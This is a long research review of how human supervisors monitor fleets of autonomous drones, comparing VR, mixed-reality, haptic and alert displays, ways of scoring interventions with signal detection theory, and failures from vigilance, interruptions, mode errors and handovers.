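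The average awareness score was 14.6 with the screens and 16.4 in VR, and participants rated their workload lower in VR. The difference in awareness was significant only when the researchers pooled the two screen versions and the two VR versions, not when they compared individual versions. The predictions made no significant difference. An earlier comparison cited by Roldán and colleagues found that VR glasses could improve spatial knowledge but increase workload.

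VR may have outperformed the screen for reasons other than immersion. In the headset, each drone had a small panel showing its battery level and task, while the screen showed these details for only one drone at a time. The VR version also had rotor sounds and vibrating controllers. A screen that showed both drones' battery levels at once might have removed much of VR's advantage.

The result is also hard to extend to a large fleet. The headset showed the whole room at full size, which wouldn't work for the 37-by-20-mile area in Wing's simulator. Participants watched but couldn't send commands. *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* points out that the study didn't test more than three robots or the effects of filtering the displayed information.

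### FleetScape and fleets of up to 15 drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed-reality headset to place a 3D model of several city buildings in the room with the supervisor. The model shows the drones in miniature, the safe boundary around each building, the planned inspection points and the surfaces the drones have already scanned. It shows the selected drone in detail and the others as simple markers. Four of the five people who worked on FleetScape had also worked on SafeSpect.

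Three flat panels float around the model: a minimap, a status board that lists each drone's state and alerts in text, and a panel with the selected drone's camera picture and controls. The supervisor can leave a drone on automatic, give it new waypoints or fly it by hand. An early version zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots said this disrupted their awareness of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler.

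Six experienced pilots tested the system, five of them licensed in Singapore. Each supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. They had to keep the drones safe and cover as many of the 532 inspection points as possible. Each fleet size came first, second and third equally often, which avoids the problem with session order in the Oregon State University–Wing experiment.

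The researchers used SAGAT, freezing each mission three times to ask questions. The first freeze came during normal flight, the second during a navigation fault, and the third when a fault coincided with drones returning to land. The questions covered mission progress, such as which buildings had drones working on them, and drone status, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

For questions about perception and comprehension, they compared the set of correct items, G, with the set in the pilot's response, R:

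score = |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|.

If drones are working on buildings A, B and C and the pilot answers B, C and D, two of the four buildings appear in both sets, so the score is 0.5. Answers to questions about the future scored 1 if they were coherent with the pilot's stated reason and 0 if they were not. Deciding this requires some judgement, so this part of the test is less objective than SAGAT usually is.

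| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness (short SART) | 7.67 | 6.1 | 4.83 |
| Workload (Bedford, 1–10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

By Xu and colleagues' own measure, awareness of drone status fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones and then barely changed, although they conclude that it declines beyond a limit of around ten. They acknowledge that their fan-out estimate of 10.6 is an upper bound. Workload was fairly high even with five drones, judged against a NASA recommendation, cited in the *SafeSpect* paper, of 3 or below on the Bedford scale for normal tasks.

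The FleetScape drones needed much more help than Wing's, which is why pilots struggled with 15 of them while Wing's pilots handled an average of 76 with little apparent strain. The researchers estimated 0.4 navigation faults per drone in each seven-minute mission, and about 38 seconds of the pilot's time for each fault. Fifteen drones would therefore have six faults, which would take up nearly four of the seven minutes.

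Two other rows in the table are harder to interpret. Awareness of mission progress held up partly because pilots got better at naming the buildings where drones were working, with scores rising from 0.65 to 0.80. The researchers attribute this to the 3D display of scanned surfaces. A simpler explanation is that 15 drones spread over five buildings will often be working on all of them, so "all five" becomes a good guess. Points covered per drone may have dropped because the 15 drones together covered about 480 of the 532 points and started to run out of points to cover.

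The pilots' comments were consistent with the scores on drone status. With five drones, they had time to plan routes and take manual control, but with 15 they mostly managed by exception. One pilot said five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and he would fly 15 only in a simulator. Pilots also had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded parts of the model and had to use the status board instead. Some wanted to group the drones by building and supervise each group as a unit.

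Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and the researchers call the study exploratory. Even a larger group would not answer the main question, whether FleetScape is better than a screen, because every pilot used the headset in every mission. The experiment compares fleet sizes, so it can show that supervising ten drones with FleetScape is harder than supervising five.

The pilots scored 0.63 for awareness of drone status when supervising ten drones with the headset, but the published results don't show how they would have scored with an ordinary monitor. The headset could therefore have raised or lowered their awareness. The pilots liked the system and rated their intention to use it at 6 out of 7, but the amateur pilots in the SafeSpect study also preferred a display that didn't help them find more defects.

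A fair test would be relatively easy to add. Each pilot could supervise all three fleet sizes with both the headset and a monitor showing the minimap, status board and camera picture, but not the 3D model. The order would vary, and each pilot would complete six missions instead of three. If the headset helped, the benefit should show up mainly in questions about height and distance, where a flat map is weakest.

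### Touch and sound

A supervisor can feel a vibration while looking at something else. Psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory predicts that tasks interfere less when they use different senses. A supervisor who is busy with a map might therefore notice a vibration on their back sooner than a new symbol on the screen.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a vibrating vest with 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University. Each participant watched one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone. After the vehicle had travelled alone for about ten seconds, a tone sounded, and then up to three other vehicles converged on it from about 50 metres away.

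Participants used camera views on three large monitors, the vest alone, or both. The vest had 40 small motors and buzzed for one second at a spot that matched the direction of each approaching vehicle. In the drone scenario, a buzz on the upper chest meant a hazard from above, and a buzz on the abdomen meant one from below. Participants then reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, and filled in SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires. Each person did 18 trials.

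| | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: self-rated awareness | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Car: workload | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Drone: self-rated awareness | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Drone: workload | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Self-rated awareness was significantly higher with the vest, whether or not participants also had the cameras. Workload didn't change significantly, but the researchers calculated a power of only 39% for the display's effect on it, so the study could easily have missed a small increase.

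Surprisingly, people with the monitors switched off rated their awareness higher than people who could see. The SART formula helps to explain this, because lower ratings of demand raise the score. In the drone scenario, the vest-only score was 5.5 points above the cameras-only score, and about 3.3 of those points came from lower demand ratings. A scene may seem less complicated to someone who can't see it. Ratings of understanding rose significantly only when participants had both the vest and the cameras.

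A self-rating also doesn't show whether participants identified the hazards correctly. Someone who felt one buzz and missed another might confidently report a single hazard. Participants said their answers aloud, so Wang and colleagues could have checked them against the simulator, but they report neither accuracy figures nor response times. A late answer could be useless, because a vehicle at 15 metres per second covers 50 metres in just over three seconds.

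The comparison also favoured the vest because it received data from the simulator on which vehicles were dangerous, while the cameras showed the scene without marking any hazards. In the drone scenario, the front and rear cameras covered 120 degrees each, so hazards from the side at the drone's own height may not have been visible. To find out whether touch itself helps, researchers would have to use on-screen arrows to give a third group the same hazard information.

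The vest's directions make sense for one drone because a buzz on the left means a hazard on the left. With 40 drones, the supervisor would also need to know which drone faces the hazard. Participants could expect a hazard after about ten seconds in every trial, whereas a fleet supervisor may wait for hours. A simpler use seems more promising for a fleet. The vest could buzz when a supervisor hasn't responded to an urgent alert, and the screen could show which drone needs help.

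Sound can do the same job without a vest. FleetScape used sounds for warnings, landings and completed surfaces, and one pilot said that listening for collision and navigation warnings was part of his mental checklist. Roldán and colleagues gave their virtual drones rotor noise so people could tell when one was close but out of view. Neither study tested the displays with the sound off, so it is unclear how much the sounds contributed.

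In a shared control room, everyone hears an alert sound, including people who aren't responsible for the drone. Headphones would solve this but make it harder to talk to colleagues. Spoken alerts also compete with radio calls, so supervisors who handle frequent calls, like the pilots in the wildfire simulation, might benefit most from vibration.

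## Whether displays improve awareness and interventions

Pilots rated themselves more aware with SafeSpect's augmented-reality display than with a tablet, and volunteers also reported greater awareness with a vibrating vest. Neither result shows that supervisors would intervene more reliably when a drone needs help. Researchers would have to record and score interventions to show that, but few do so in display experiments.

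### How to score an intervention

For every event, the supervisor either acts or waits, and the event either needs action or doesn't.

| | Action needed | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor acts | Hit | Needless intervention |
| Supervisor waits | Miss | Correct restraint |

Suppose a company tests two displays with 200 simulated events each. In both tests, 20 events need action and 180 don't.

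| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Misses | 4 | 2 |
| Needless interventions | 18 of 180 (10%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |

Supervisors using display B missed half as many of the events that mattered, but they intervened needlessly twice as often. To find out whether B helped them tell events that mattered from those that didn't, the company can calculate their sensitivity (d′, or "d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory.

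The theory assumes that each event gives the supervisor an impression of danger. Events that need action give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the supervisor acts when the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(needless-intervention rate),

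where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

- Display A: z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1
- Display B: z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 ≈ 2.1

Supervisors could tell the events apart equally well with both displays. Display B only made them more willing to act, and the company could probably have achieved the same effect with display A by telling them to act when in doubt. A display that produced 18 hits and only 18 needless interventions would help them tell the events apart better, with a d′ of about 2.6.

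The company may still want supervisors who intervene more readily. With display B, they catch two more emergencies but make 18 more needless interventions, or nine for each extra emergency caught. That is a good trade if a needless intervention pauses departures for two minutes and a missed emergency could lead to a collision with a helicopter, but a much worse one if each needless intervention lands a drone in a street.

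Counts of hits and misses also omit how quickly supervisors responded and whether they chose the right action. If the supervisor has 30 seconds to respond to each event and three of display B's 18 hits come later than that, only 15 were useful. A supervisor who lands the wrong drone leaves the original problem unsolved and creates a second one. Researchers should therefore set a deadline and a correct command for each event before the test, and report late and wrong actions separately. Average delay alone can mislead because it usually covers only the events that people responded to. If a display causes supervisors to miss the hardest events, their average response time may fall.

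A convincing test needs many events. With only 20 events that need action, the 95% confidence interval for display A's d′ runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, even if the events are independent. The company would need more than ten times as many events to have an 80% chance of distinguishing display A from the better display, which has a d′ of 2.6.

### What the reviews of swarm interfaces found

Hocraffer and Nam (2017) analysed 27 papers in *A meta-analysis of human-system interfaces in unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) swarm management*, the best-known review of screens for controlling several drones. They concluded that situation awareness generally improves when users can customize the interface for themselves and the mission, and when the swarm is given more autonomy to reduce the operator's workload.

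More autonomy gives operators less to do, so any benefit may come from the lighter workload rather than from a better display. It can also worsen the out-of-the-loop problem. Customization has a drawback too, because it lets users hide a panel that carries an alert.

*Current Challenges in Mission Planning Systems for UAVs*, a review by Huttner and Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center, summarises Hocraffer and Nam's meta-analysis in more detail. Two of the studies it covers found that speech controls, touch interfaces and other channels could reduce errors and workload and speed up commands, particularly for novices. Hocraffer and Nam also recommended that interfaces minimise switching between drones and tasks, which fits NASA's results with several aircraft. They expected touch, sound, motion and augmented reality to improve awareness significantly, but this was a forecast and a call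 for research. They found very few guidelines that applied across different uses of swarms.

Huttner and Friedrich then searched for newer work and found 242 publications from 2017 to 2023, of which 25 were relevant. Nine were experimental evaluations and eight were proofs of concept, which show that a design can work without necessarily testing how well people use it. The experiments included gesture control, a pointing device for flying a quadcopter and a comparison of screens for people filming with drones. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a supervisor notices one failing drone among 40.

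### Displays that explain the machine's advice

Experiments on transparency come closest to measuring intervention quality. Participants must accept or reject a machine's advice. The researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count rejections of wrong advice as hits and rejections of right advice as needless interventions.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment of this kind. Participants had to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by considering capabilities such as fuel consumption, along with how much each capability mattered and how the environment affected it. Software called the Recommender proposed Plan A, and participants could accept it or choose Plan B.

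Each participant worked with low and high transparency. The low version showed how the Recommender assessed the importance of the vehicles' capabilities, roughly level 1 of the SAT model. The high version added information from levels 2 and 3, including how the Recommender made its calculations. Some participants also saw how confident the Recommender was. Participants used the advice more accurately with higher transparency, but the confidence information didn't improve their accuracy.

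The Recommender was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would also score 75% overall without reading the explanations or catching any errors. Researchers therefore need to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an experiment in which correct acceptances and correct rejections both rose with transparency, and a similar experiment that replicated the result. If both rates rise, d′ must rise too, so the displays improved people's judgement rather than merely making them more trusting or more suspicious. The review also cites some evidence that people started evasive manoeuvres sooner and evaluated plans faster. These findings are probably the best evidence that a display can improve decisions about uncrewed vehicles.

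The typical benefit seems to be modest. For *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, researchers at the University of Western Australia recruited 73 undergraduates, who each completed 150 missions. They based the sample size on their earlier transparency experiments, which had found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If individual differences follow a normal curve, an effect that size means about two in three people use advice more accurately with high transparency than with low.

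Each added level of explanation may also help less than the one before. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared medium with high transparency and left out the low level because earlier studies had consistently found poor outcomes with it. A fleet designer might reasonably start with the medium level, which gives the machine's reasons, and add predictions where tests show they help.

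These experiments differ from fleet supervision in two important ways. Participants deal with one recommendation at a time and know when a decision is due, so the task doesn't test whether they would notice a problem unprompted. The advice is also wrong often enough to keep them alert, whereas a delivery supervisor may see thousands of correct reroutes before a bad one.

Explanations from several drones also take time to read. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports workload ratings from people recruited online who followed several drones. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two scenarios with multiple events. Pairing each event with the drone's response, such as a fault and the return it caused, helped participants keep the drones' actions apart. But the busier scenarios had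 more events as well as more explanations, so we can't tell from these ratings how much of the extra workload came from the explanations.

### NASA's tests of alerts and automation aids

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues report further results from NASA's simulation with one, three or five large drones, in which pilots had to switch between aircraft to resolve traffic conflicts. The 15 pilots had mostly military experience and averaged about 1,700 hours with uncrewed aircraft. Each flew all three fleet sizes for 40 minutes, in varying order. They also had to send aircraft to survey points and keep them circling there for a set time.

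| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts where separation was lost | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time before sending an aircraft back to its route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time circling after a survey was finished | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Surveys completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

The pilots kept their aircraft safely apart in 99% of conflicts. Only one of the three failures came from a late response. In the other two, pilots avoided the traffic and then turned back towards their route too soon.

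Participants were much slower at tasks that had no alert. No sound signalled the end of a conflict, so they turned to other aircraft and left the first one off course. With five aircraft, they let finished surveys run on for more than three and a half minutes. Monk and colleagues conclude that managing several aircraft significantly delayed actions that had no alert. This is a good reason for fleet designers to add a cue when an aircraft is ready for its next command, as well as when it is in danger.

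But the experiment varied the number of aircraft and kept the display the same, so it can't show how much the alerts helped. Each scripted conflict also needed a manoeuvre, so the study measured hits and delay but didn't test whether pilots would hold back when traffic was harmless. It also had too few failures to establish a safe fleet size, since two losses in 89 conflicts are compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

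Earlier NASA simulations compared different displays, with each pilot controlling one aircraft. Monk and colleagues say that coloured alerts and suggested manoeuvres improved performance in those studies, and that loading a recommended manoeuvre into the controls sped up responses. After the newer simulation, pilots asked for the screen to switch automatically to the aircraft in conflict. This could save the two or three seconds they spent switching, but with two conflicts at once, the screen could switch away from an aircraft they were about to steer. NASA would have to test it with both single and simultaneous conflicts.

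The NASA study *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* compared automated and manual rerouting of small delivery drones. An unplanned airspace closure forced participants to reroute several aircraft at once. With the automation aid, they responded faster, chose more efficient routes and rated their workload significantly lower. The aid made no significant difference to whether they avoided the closed airspace, because they nearly always succeeded without it.

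The aid clearly made the work easier, but the task left little room for it to make interventions more successful. A harder test would give people less time or include an automated route that looks reasonable but is wrong. The size of the speed advantage is also uncertain. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, participants took part remotely and told a researcher in the laboratory which commands to enter. Dictating a manual reroute probably takes longer than dictating approval of an automated one, so this arrangement may have exaggerated the advantage.

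NASA has since revised its MPATH control station. Trainees had found motor failures hard to spot, so the designers added a panel with motor readings. They also made it clearer whether the avoidance software is active. In *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, Petty and Ghatas describe a simulation with the revised station. NASA staff each flew one aircraft through five scenarios and filled in questionnaires on awareness, workload and usability. The simulation didn't include the old display, so the ratings can't show whether the motor panel helps people notice a failing motor sooner.

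### Whether better awareness leads to better action

Many display studies measure awareness on the assumption that people who know more will act better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from several fields, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, which suggests that the assumption is right on average. By a common convention, a moderate correlation is about 0.3, which would account for only 9% of the variation in performance, so measuring a modest gain in awareness would be a poor substitute for measuring interventions.

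The most detailed recent evidence from robot swarms comes from Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*. They asked 31 people to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots searched by themselves but couldn't detect certain hazards, and any robot that entered a hazard was lost. Participants received messages about these hazards on a tablet and tapped squares on a map to keep the robots out. They could also swipe to push nearby robots in one direction.

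Hazards appeared at scattered points, moved around or spread like a fire. Participants did each version twice, for five minutes each time. The researchers froze every task twice to ask 14 SAGAT questions, and participants rated their own awareness with SART afterwards.

Averaged over the second round, tested awareness had a correlation of −0.61 with the robots' distance from the target, meaning that people with higher scores tended to get their robots closer. The correlations were −0.64 for perception, −0.60 for prediction and −0.32 for comprehension. Self-rated awareness had no significant correlation with distance.

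This supports the case for testing people's awareness instead of asking them to rate it. The study found a correlation of −0.51 between test scores and self-ratings. Wattearachchi and colleagues interpret this as agreement, but unless the sign is a mistake, people who scored higher on the test tended to rate themselves lower.

The correlation of −0.61 is unreliable for two reasons. The researchers focused on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, a choice that tends to exaggerate the relationship. With 31 people, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, at roughly −0.33 to −0.79.

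It is also unclear whether awareness improved performance. Good performance may instead have raised the awareness scores. The tablet showed only a rough target area until a robot reached the target, so someone whose robots had already arrived could more easily answer questions about the target's position. A tight group of robots is also easier to describe than a scattered one. General ability may have raised both performance and awareness scores.

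Changes between the rounds also suggest that performance doesn't depend simply on situation awareness. The median distance to the target fell from 7.8 metres to 2.5 with scattered hazards, but rose from 2.4 metres to 9.5 with moving hazards. Overall SAGAT scores didn't change significantly in either case, so something other than awareness must explain most of the change in performance.

A second paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), covers the same participants' results in more detail. It reports that at least one robot got within 12 metres of the target in 98% of tasks, and presents this as a success for the interface. But the robots could find the target without help, and the study had no condition with another display or without a human. The person's main job was to prevent losses, and in 48% of tasks participants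 lost six or more of the 20 robots. Moving hazards caused the most losses, with a median of seven. Counts of correctly marked hazards, missed hazards and needlessly blocked squares would have measured the participants' interventions better than the final distance to the target does.

Better awareness may not improve people's actions if they can't use what they know or don't know how to. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study in which pilots scored better on awareness in a new fighter aircraft, but their missions went less well than expected, partly because they hadn't adapted their tactics. A Wing supervisor who foresees a conflict with a helicopter is even less able to act on that awareness, because they can't steer the drone.

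A good alert can prompt a good intervention from someone who wasn't aware of the problem a few seconds earlier. In NASA's detect-and-avoid simulation, pilots sometimes didn't notice a second conflict until its alert rose to the highest level, but they usually still had time to manoeuvre. Alerts can't help with changes the software doesn't flag, like the weather reports that half of Wing's pilots were slow to notice in the study by Adams and colleagues.

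#### Objections to the concept

Some researchers think situation awareness explains less than it appears to. John Flach warned in the 1990s that the idea easily becomes circular. Investigators say that an operator made an error because the operator had lost awareness, and their evidence for the loss is the error. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later called it a folk model, a familiar label that people mistake for an explanation.

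SAGAT largely overcomes the circularity objection because it measures what people know separately from what they do, so an experiment can show when someone scores well but acts badly. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because a designer who learns only that "the supervisor lost awareness" still doesn't know whether the alert was too quiet, the map was too crowded or the supervisor was busy with another drone.

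Researchers evaluating fleet displays should keep the awareness questions but tie them to specific decisions. "Which drone will land short of its nest?" is useful because a supervisor who doesn't know can't choose a landing site for it. A question about the exact altitude of a healthy drone mostly tests memory. Researchers can then check whether people who answered the relevant question correctly also gave the right command and, if they didn't, investigate why.

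### How a clear display can raise misplaced trust

Overtrust means relying on automation more than its reliability justifies. A clear display can encourage overtrust, because an easy-to-follow explanation looks like evidence that somebody has checked the facts.

Suppose a fault in a drone's wind sensor hides a strong headwind. The display shows that the drone is returning, that the wind is light and that the drone will land with 24% battery. This covers all three levels of the SAT model and is consistent, but the reason and the prediction are wrong because both depend on the faulty sensor. A row showing only a falling battery level might have been safer, since an unsure supervisor would have more reason to check the weather.

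An explanation may only make the machine's advice more persuasive if operators have nothing to check it against. In the experiments where transparency helped people reject bad advice, participants could see the vehicles' capabilities, their importance and the environmental conditions, so a more detailed explanation made mistakes easier to find.

A display can raise overall accuracy without helping supervisors tell right proposals from wrong ones. Suppose a supervisor accepts 80% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones with a plain display, but 90% and 47% with a more polished one. Sensitivity, which measures how well the supervisor tells the two apart, is about 1.4 with both displays. But if the system is right 75% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 81%, because most proposals should be accepted. The company would therefore record an improvement even though its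 supervisor approved many more wrong proposals.

Trust also affects which tasks people want to leave to automation. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed videos of 6 or 12 delivery drones to ten people with a Part 107 certificate or at least ten hours of drone experience. Participants rated how much of each stage they would automate, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The average was 84 for departure and flight to the customer, which included monitoring the batteries. One participant called checking battery levels "time-consuming and irrelevant".

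People with more trust preferred more automation for departure, delivery and return. The sample was small, and the analysis seems to treat each person's answers about the two fleet sizes as coming from different people, so the evidence is weaker than its significance levels suggest. Participants also rated each stage before hearing about a possible problem in it, and they never had to intervene. Their preferences may be sensible if the automation is reliable, but the study can't show whether their trust matched the system's reliability, so it can't distinguish justified trust from overtrust.

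A designer can reduce the risk by showing evidence from a different source than the conclusion. In the headwind example, the display could show the wind measured by neighbouring drones beside the faulty drone's own estimate, and flag the difference. The comparison will probably help only if supervisors have time to look at it. A display test should therefore include some convincing but wrong explanations, and compare how often supervisors accept those with how often they accept correct ones.

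### The main studies side by side

| Study | Comparison display | Awareness | Interventions measured | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* | Yes, different levels of transparency | No awareness score | Yes, accepting or rejecting advice | Undergraduates in the second study |
| Monk and colleagues | None; 1, 3 or 5 aircraft | Questions asked, but no scores reported | Yes, lost separation and delay | 15 experienced drone pilots, mostly military |
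| *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* | Yes, automated or manual rerouting | Ratings of whether the displays gave enough information | Yes, avoidance, delay and route efficiency | Pilots |
| Wattearachchi and colleagues | None | Tested and self-rated | Indirectly, through robots lost and distance from the target | 31 people, mainly students |
| Zhang and colleagues | None; 6 or 12 drones | Not measured | No | 10 people with a certificate or at least 10 hours' experience |
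| Adams and colleagues | None; smaller or larger fleets | Tested | Partly, pausing for bad weather | 6 working fleet supervisors |

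## How supervision breaks down

In nearly all of these experiments, participants knew that something would go wrong within minutes. A supervisor on an ordinary shift has no such warning. When trouble starts, they may be bored, on the phone or mistaken about what a drone is doing.

### Long quiet periods

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A fleet supervisor has a similar task when the software fails to flag a problem. The display looks normal except for one detail, such as a drone circling when it should fly straight. After hundreds of uneventful flights, the supervisor has little reason to look for it.

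Shorter turns at the display, the obvious remedy, would add handovers, and an open problem could get lost at any of them. With half-hour turns, each desk would change operators 15 times in an eight-hour shift.

A company could also test supervisors by planting fake faults. Airport X-ray software does this by adding pictures of weapons to scans of real bags, which keeps screeners in practice and shows which of them miss the weapons. The method is harder to use with a fleet. If supervisors see one planted fault per shift and a real one every 200 shifts, they have good reason to assume that any fault is a test. The console must also keep their response to a planted fault from reaching a real drone, and a bug in that function could block a real command.

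### Interruptions

A call from a nest or a chat message takes the supervisor's attention off the fleet. When they look back, the display shows the current situation but not necessarily what has changed. Their memory of the earlier situation has faded, and people are bad at noticing changes that happen while they are looking elsewhere, a failure psychologists call change blindness.

Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, summarise earlier experiments, which had mixed results for several vehicles. In a 2014 experiment, interrupted students scored lower on comprehension but not significantly lower on perception. In an older one, experts who concentrated more on a chat window performed worse, though they answered awareness questions about as accurately as others.

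#### The DRACO study

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Chancey and Politowicz designed a more thorough test called DRACO (Distracted Remote-operators in Autonomous Concepts of Operation). Each participant watches ten recordings of highly automated air taxis on the MPATH display, five with two aircraft and five with four. Participants can't give commands, but they must stay aware enough of each aircraft that they could act.

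A memory task interrupts the recordings. Symbols appear at different places on the screen, and the participant reports whether each one is in the same place as the symbol three steps earlier. The task occupies the spatial memory that the participant also needs for the aircraft. The interruptions vary in length and in the share of time they take up, so the researchers can compare one long interruption with several short ones. Some recordings have no interruptions.

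Each recording lasts about ten minutes and pauses three times for 75 seconds of SAGAT questions, such as where the aircraft are and which sector each will enter next. Participants also state their confidence in each answer, which could reveal people who are confident but wrong. The researchers also use an eye tracker, self-ratings of awareness and workload, and a test of how well participants understand how the system fits together.

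The researchers planned to test 30 people who had either a Part 107 certificate and drone experience or at least a private pilot's licence. They calculated that 25 would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference in awareness. They expected awareness to fall with longer or more frequent interruptions and with more aircraft, but to fall less among people who understood the system well. They left open whether people would do best with no interruptions, because boredom can also reduce awareness.

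No final results appear to be public. Chancey and Politowicz had eight participants when they presented the study in October 2024, and they planned to finish the main analysis in January 2025. Even clear results would be better evidence about awareness than about interventions, since participants only watch. The memory task is also unrelated to the aircraft, whereas a call from a nest may well concern a drone on the screen.

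#### Helping supervisors catch up

A display can list what happened while the supervisor was busy. Scott, Sasangohar and Cummings built such a tool for people who supervise teams in a control room. It put past changes on a timeline, and the supervisor could select one to see more about it on the main display. The first user study gave mixed results, and the tool worsened recovery time. Reading a history takes time, so the list should probably be short and leave out changes that no longer matter.

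The console could instead hold routine messages until the supervisor is free. But the software may wrongly classify a message as routine, such as a nest worker's note that a drone "sounds odd", and it can't stop colleagues from interrupting in person.

### Mistaken control mode

A mode error occurs when someone gives a command that would be right in one mode while the aircraft is in another. For example, a drone might pause to let a helicopter pass while the supervisor thinks it is already returning to its nest. The supervisor sees an icon in roughly the right place and a small "HOLD" label, and leaves the drone alone while its battery drains.

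Chancey and Politowicz cite research that found airline pilots sometimes fail to notice a change in the light that indicates their flight mode. They suspect the same thing may have happened to drone operators in their own earlier work.

A supervisor can also be wrong about the mode of a whole fleet. One who pauses departures just before the end of a shift may forget to tell the next supervisor, who then sees no drones in the air and assumes demand is low. In the opposite case, the new supervisor believes departures are paused while drones keep launching into a storm.

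Bigger labels help only if operators look at them. A safer design shows the mode when the operator gives a command, for example "Drone 17 is holding. Send it home?" The console could also reject commands that make no sense in the current mode, but if its information is out of date, it may reject a command that would have helped. Having fewer modes reduces the risk more reliably. Wing's supervisors can only pause the system or order a landing, so they have little chance to confuse commands, but they also have fewer ways to deal with an unusual problem.

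### Handing over an unhealthy aircraft

A mechanical failure is one reason to hand an aircraft to someone else. Urban Air Mobility News also mentions take-off, landing and crowded airspace, all of which can overload one person.

Aptima reports that Langley's handover plan includes flow charts for deciding when to pass an "unhealthy" aircraft to a second operator. The plan also compares the equipment, team structure, communications and contingencies of single-aircraft flights with those of 1:N operations (one operator, several aircraft) and m:N operations (several operators, several aircraft). The full document was still unpublished in July 2025. Politowicz said it would recommend ways to organise the team and the radio links for handovers.

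The alternative is to leave the faulty drone with the supervisor who already knows about it and hand over the healthy ones, which are easy to take over but add to the colleagues' fleets. Moving the faulty drone keeps everyone else's fleet nearly the same size, but the person who takes it over has to understand a developing emergency. Aptima's summary doesn't list what that person must learn, but at a minimum it would seem to be this:

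| The new supervisor needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Which drone it is and where | Drone 22, two miles north of the nest at 200 feet |
| What is wrong, and how certain that is | One motor is overheating, and a second sensor agrees |
| What the drone is doing | Returning automatically |
| What it will do if nobody acts | Land in a park in three minutes |
| Which commands it has received | "Land at site B", sent 20 seconds ago but not confirmed |
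| Who is in command | The first supervisor, until the second one accepts |

An unconfirmed command is easy to leave out of a handover, and leaving it out is dangerous. If the new supervisor sends the drone to site C and an earlier order for site B arrives late, the drone may change course again. The last row matters because two people can end up giving the drone orders, or nobody may take responsibility for it because each thinks the other has it.

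An 80-word briefing takes 32 seconds at a normal speaking speed. If the new supervisor then needs 20 seconds to find the drone and check its state, and 10 more to send a command, the handover takes about a minute. The console can shorten the briefing by showing most of the table automatically, but the new supervisor still has to read it.

Some failures happen too fast for a supervisor to prevent a crash. In June 2026, a motor arm folded on a British police drone flying at about 380 feet. According to UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed* (2026), the controller displayed a warning to land and check the arms, and further warnings followed nine seconds later. The pilot looked up and saw the drone falling. A normal descent from that height, at five metres a second, takes 23 seconds, so even an immediate landing command would have been too late. Investigators found that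 one arm was not properly locked and that the checklist didn't require a fresh check before every flight. A fleet supervisor in a control room could do no better than the pilot did, so the remedy is better inspection on the ground.

Handovers also raise security problems. At the same meeting, Chris Lyman of the US Army said the system must verify that the new operator is authorized to control the aircraft and determine whether it has been compromised. He also asked what should happen when communications are limited and status updates are inconsistent. If these checks need a working network, they may fail when a handover is most urgent.

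### Lost and delayed links

When the link to a drone fails, its icon freezes or follows the expected route, and the supervisor has to rely on the drone's programmed response, such as returning home.

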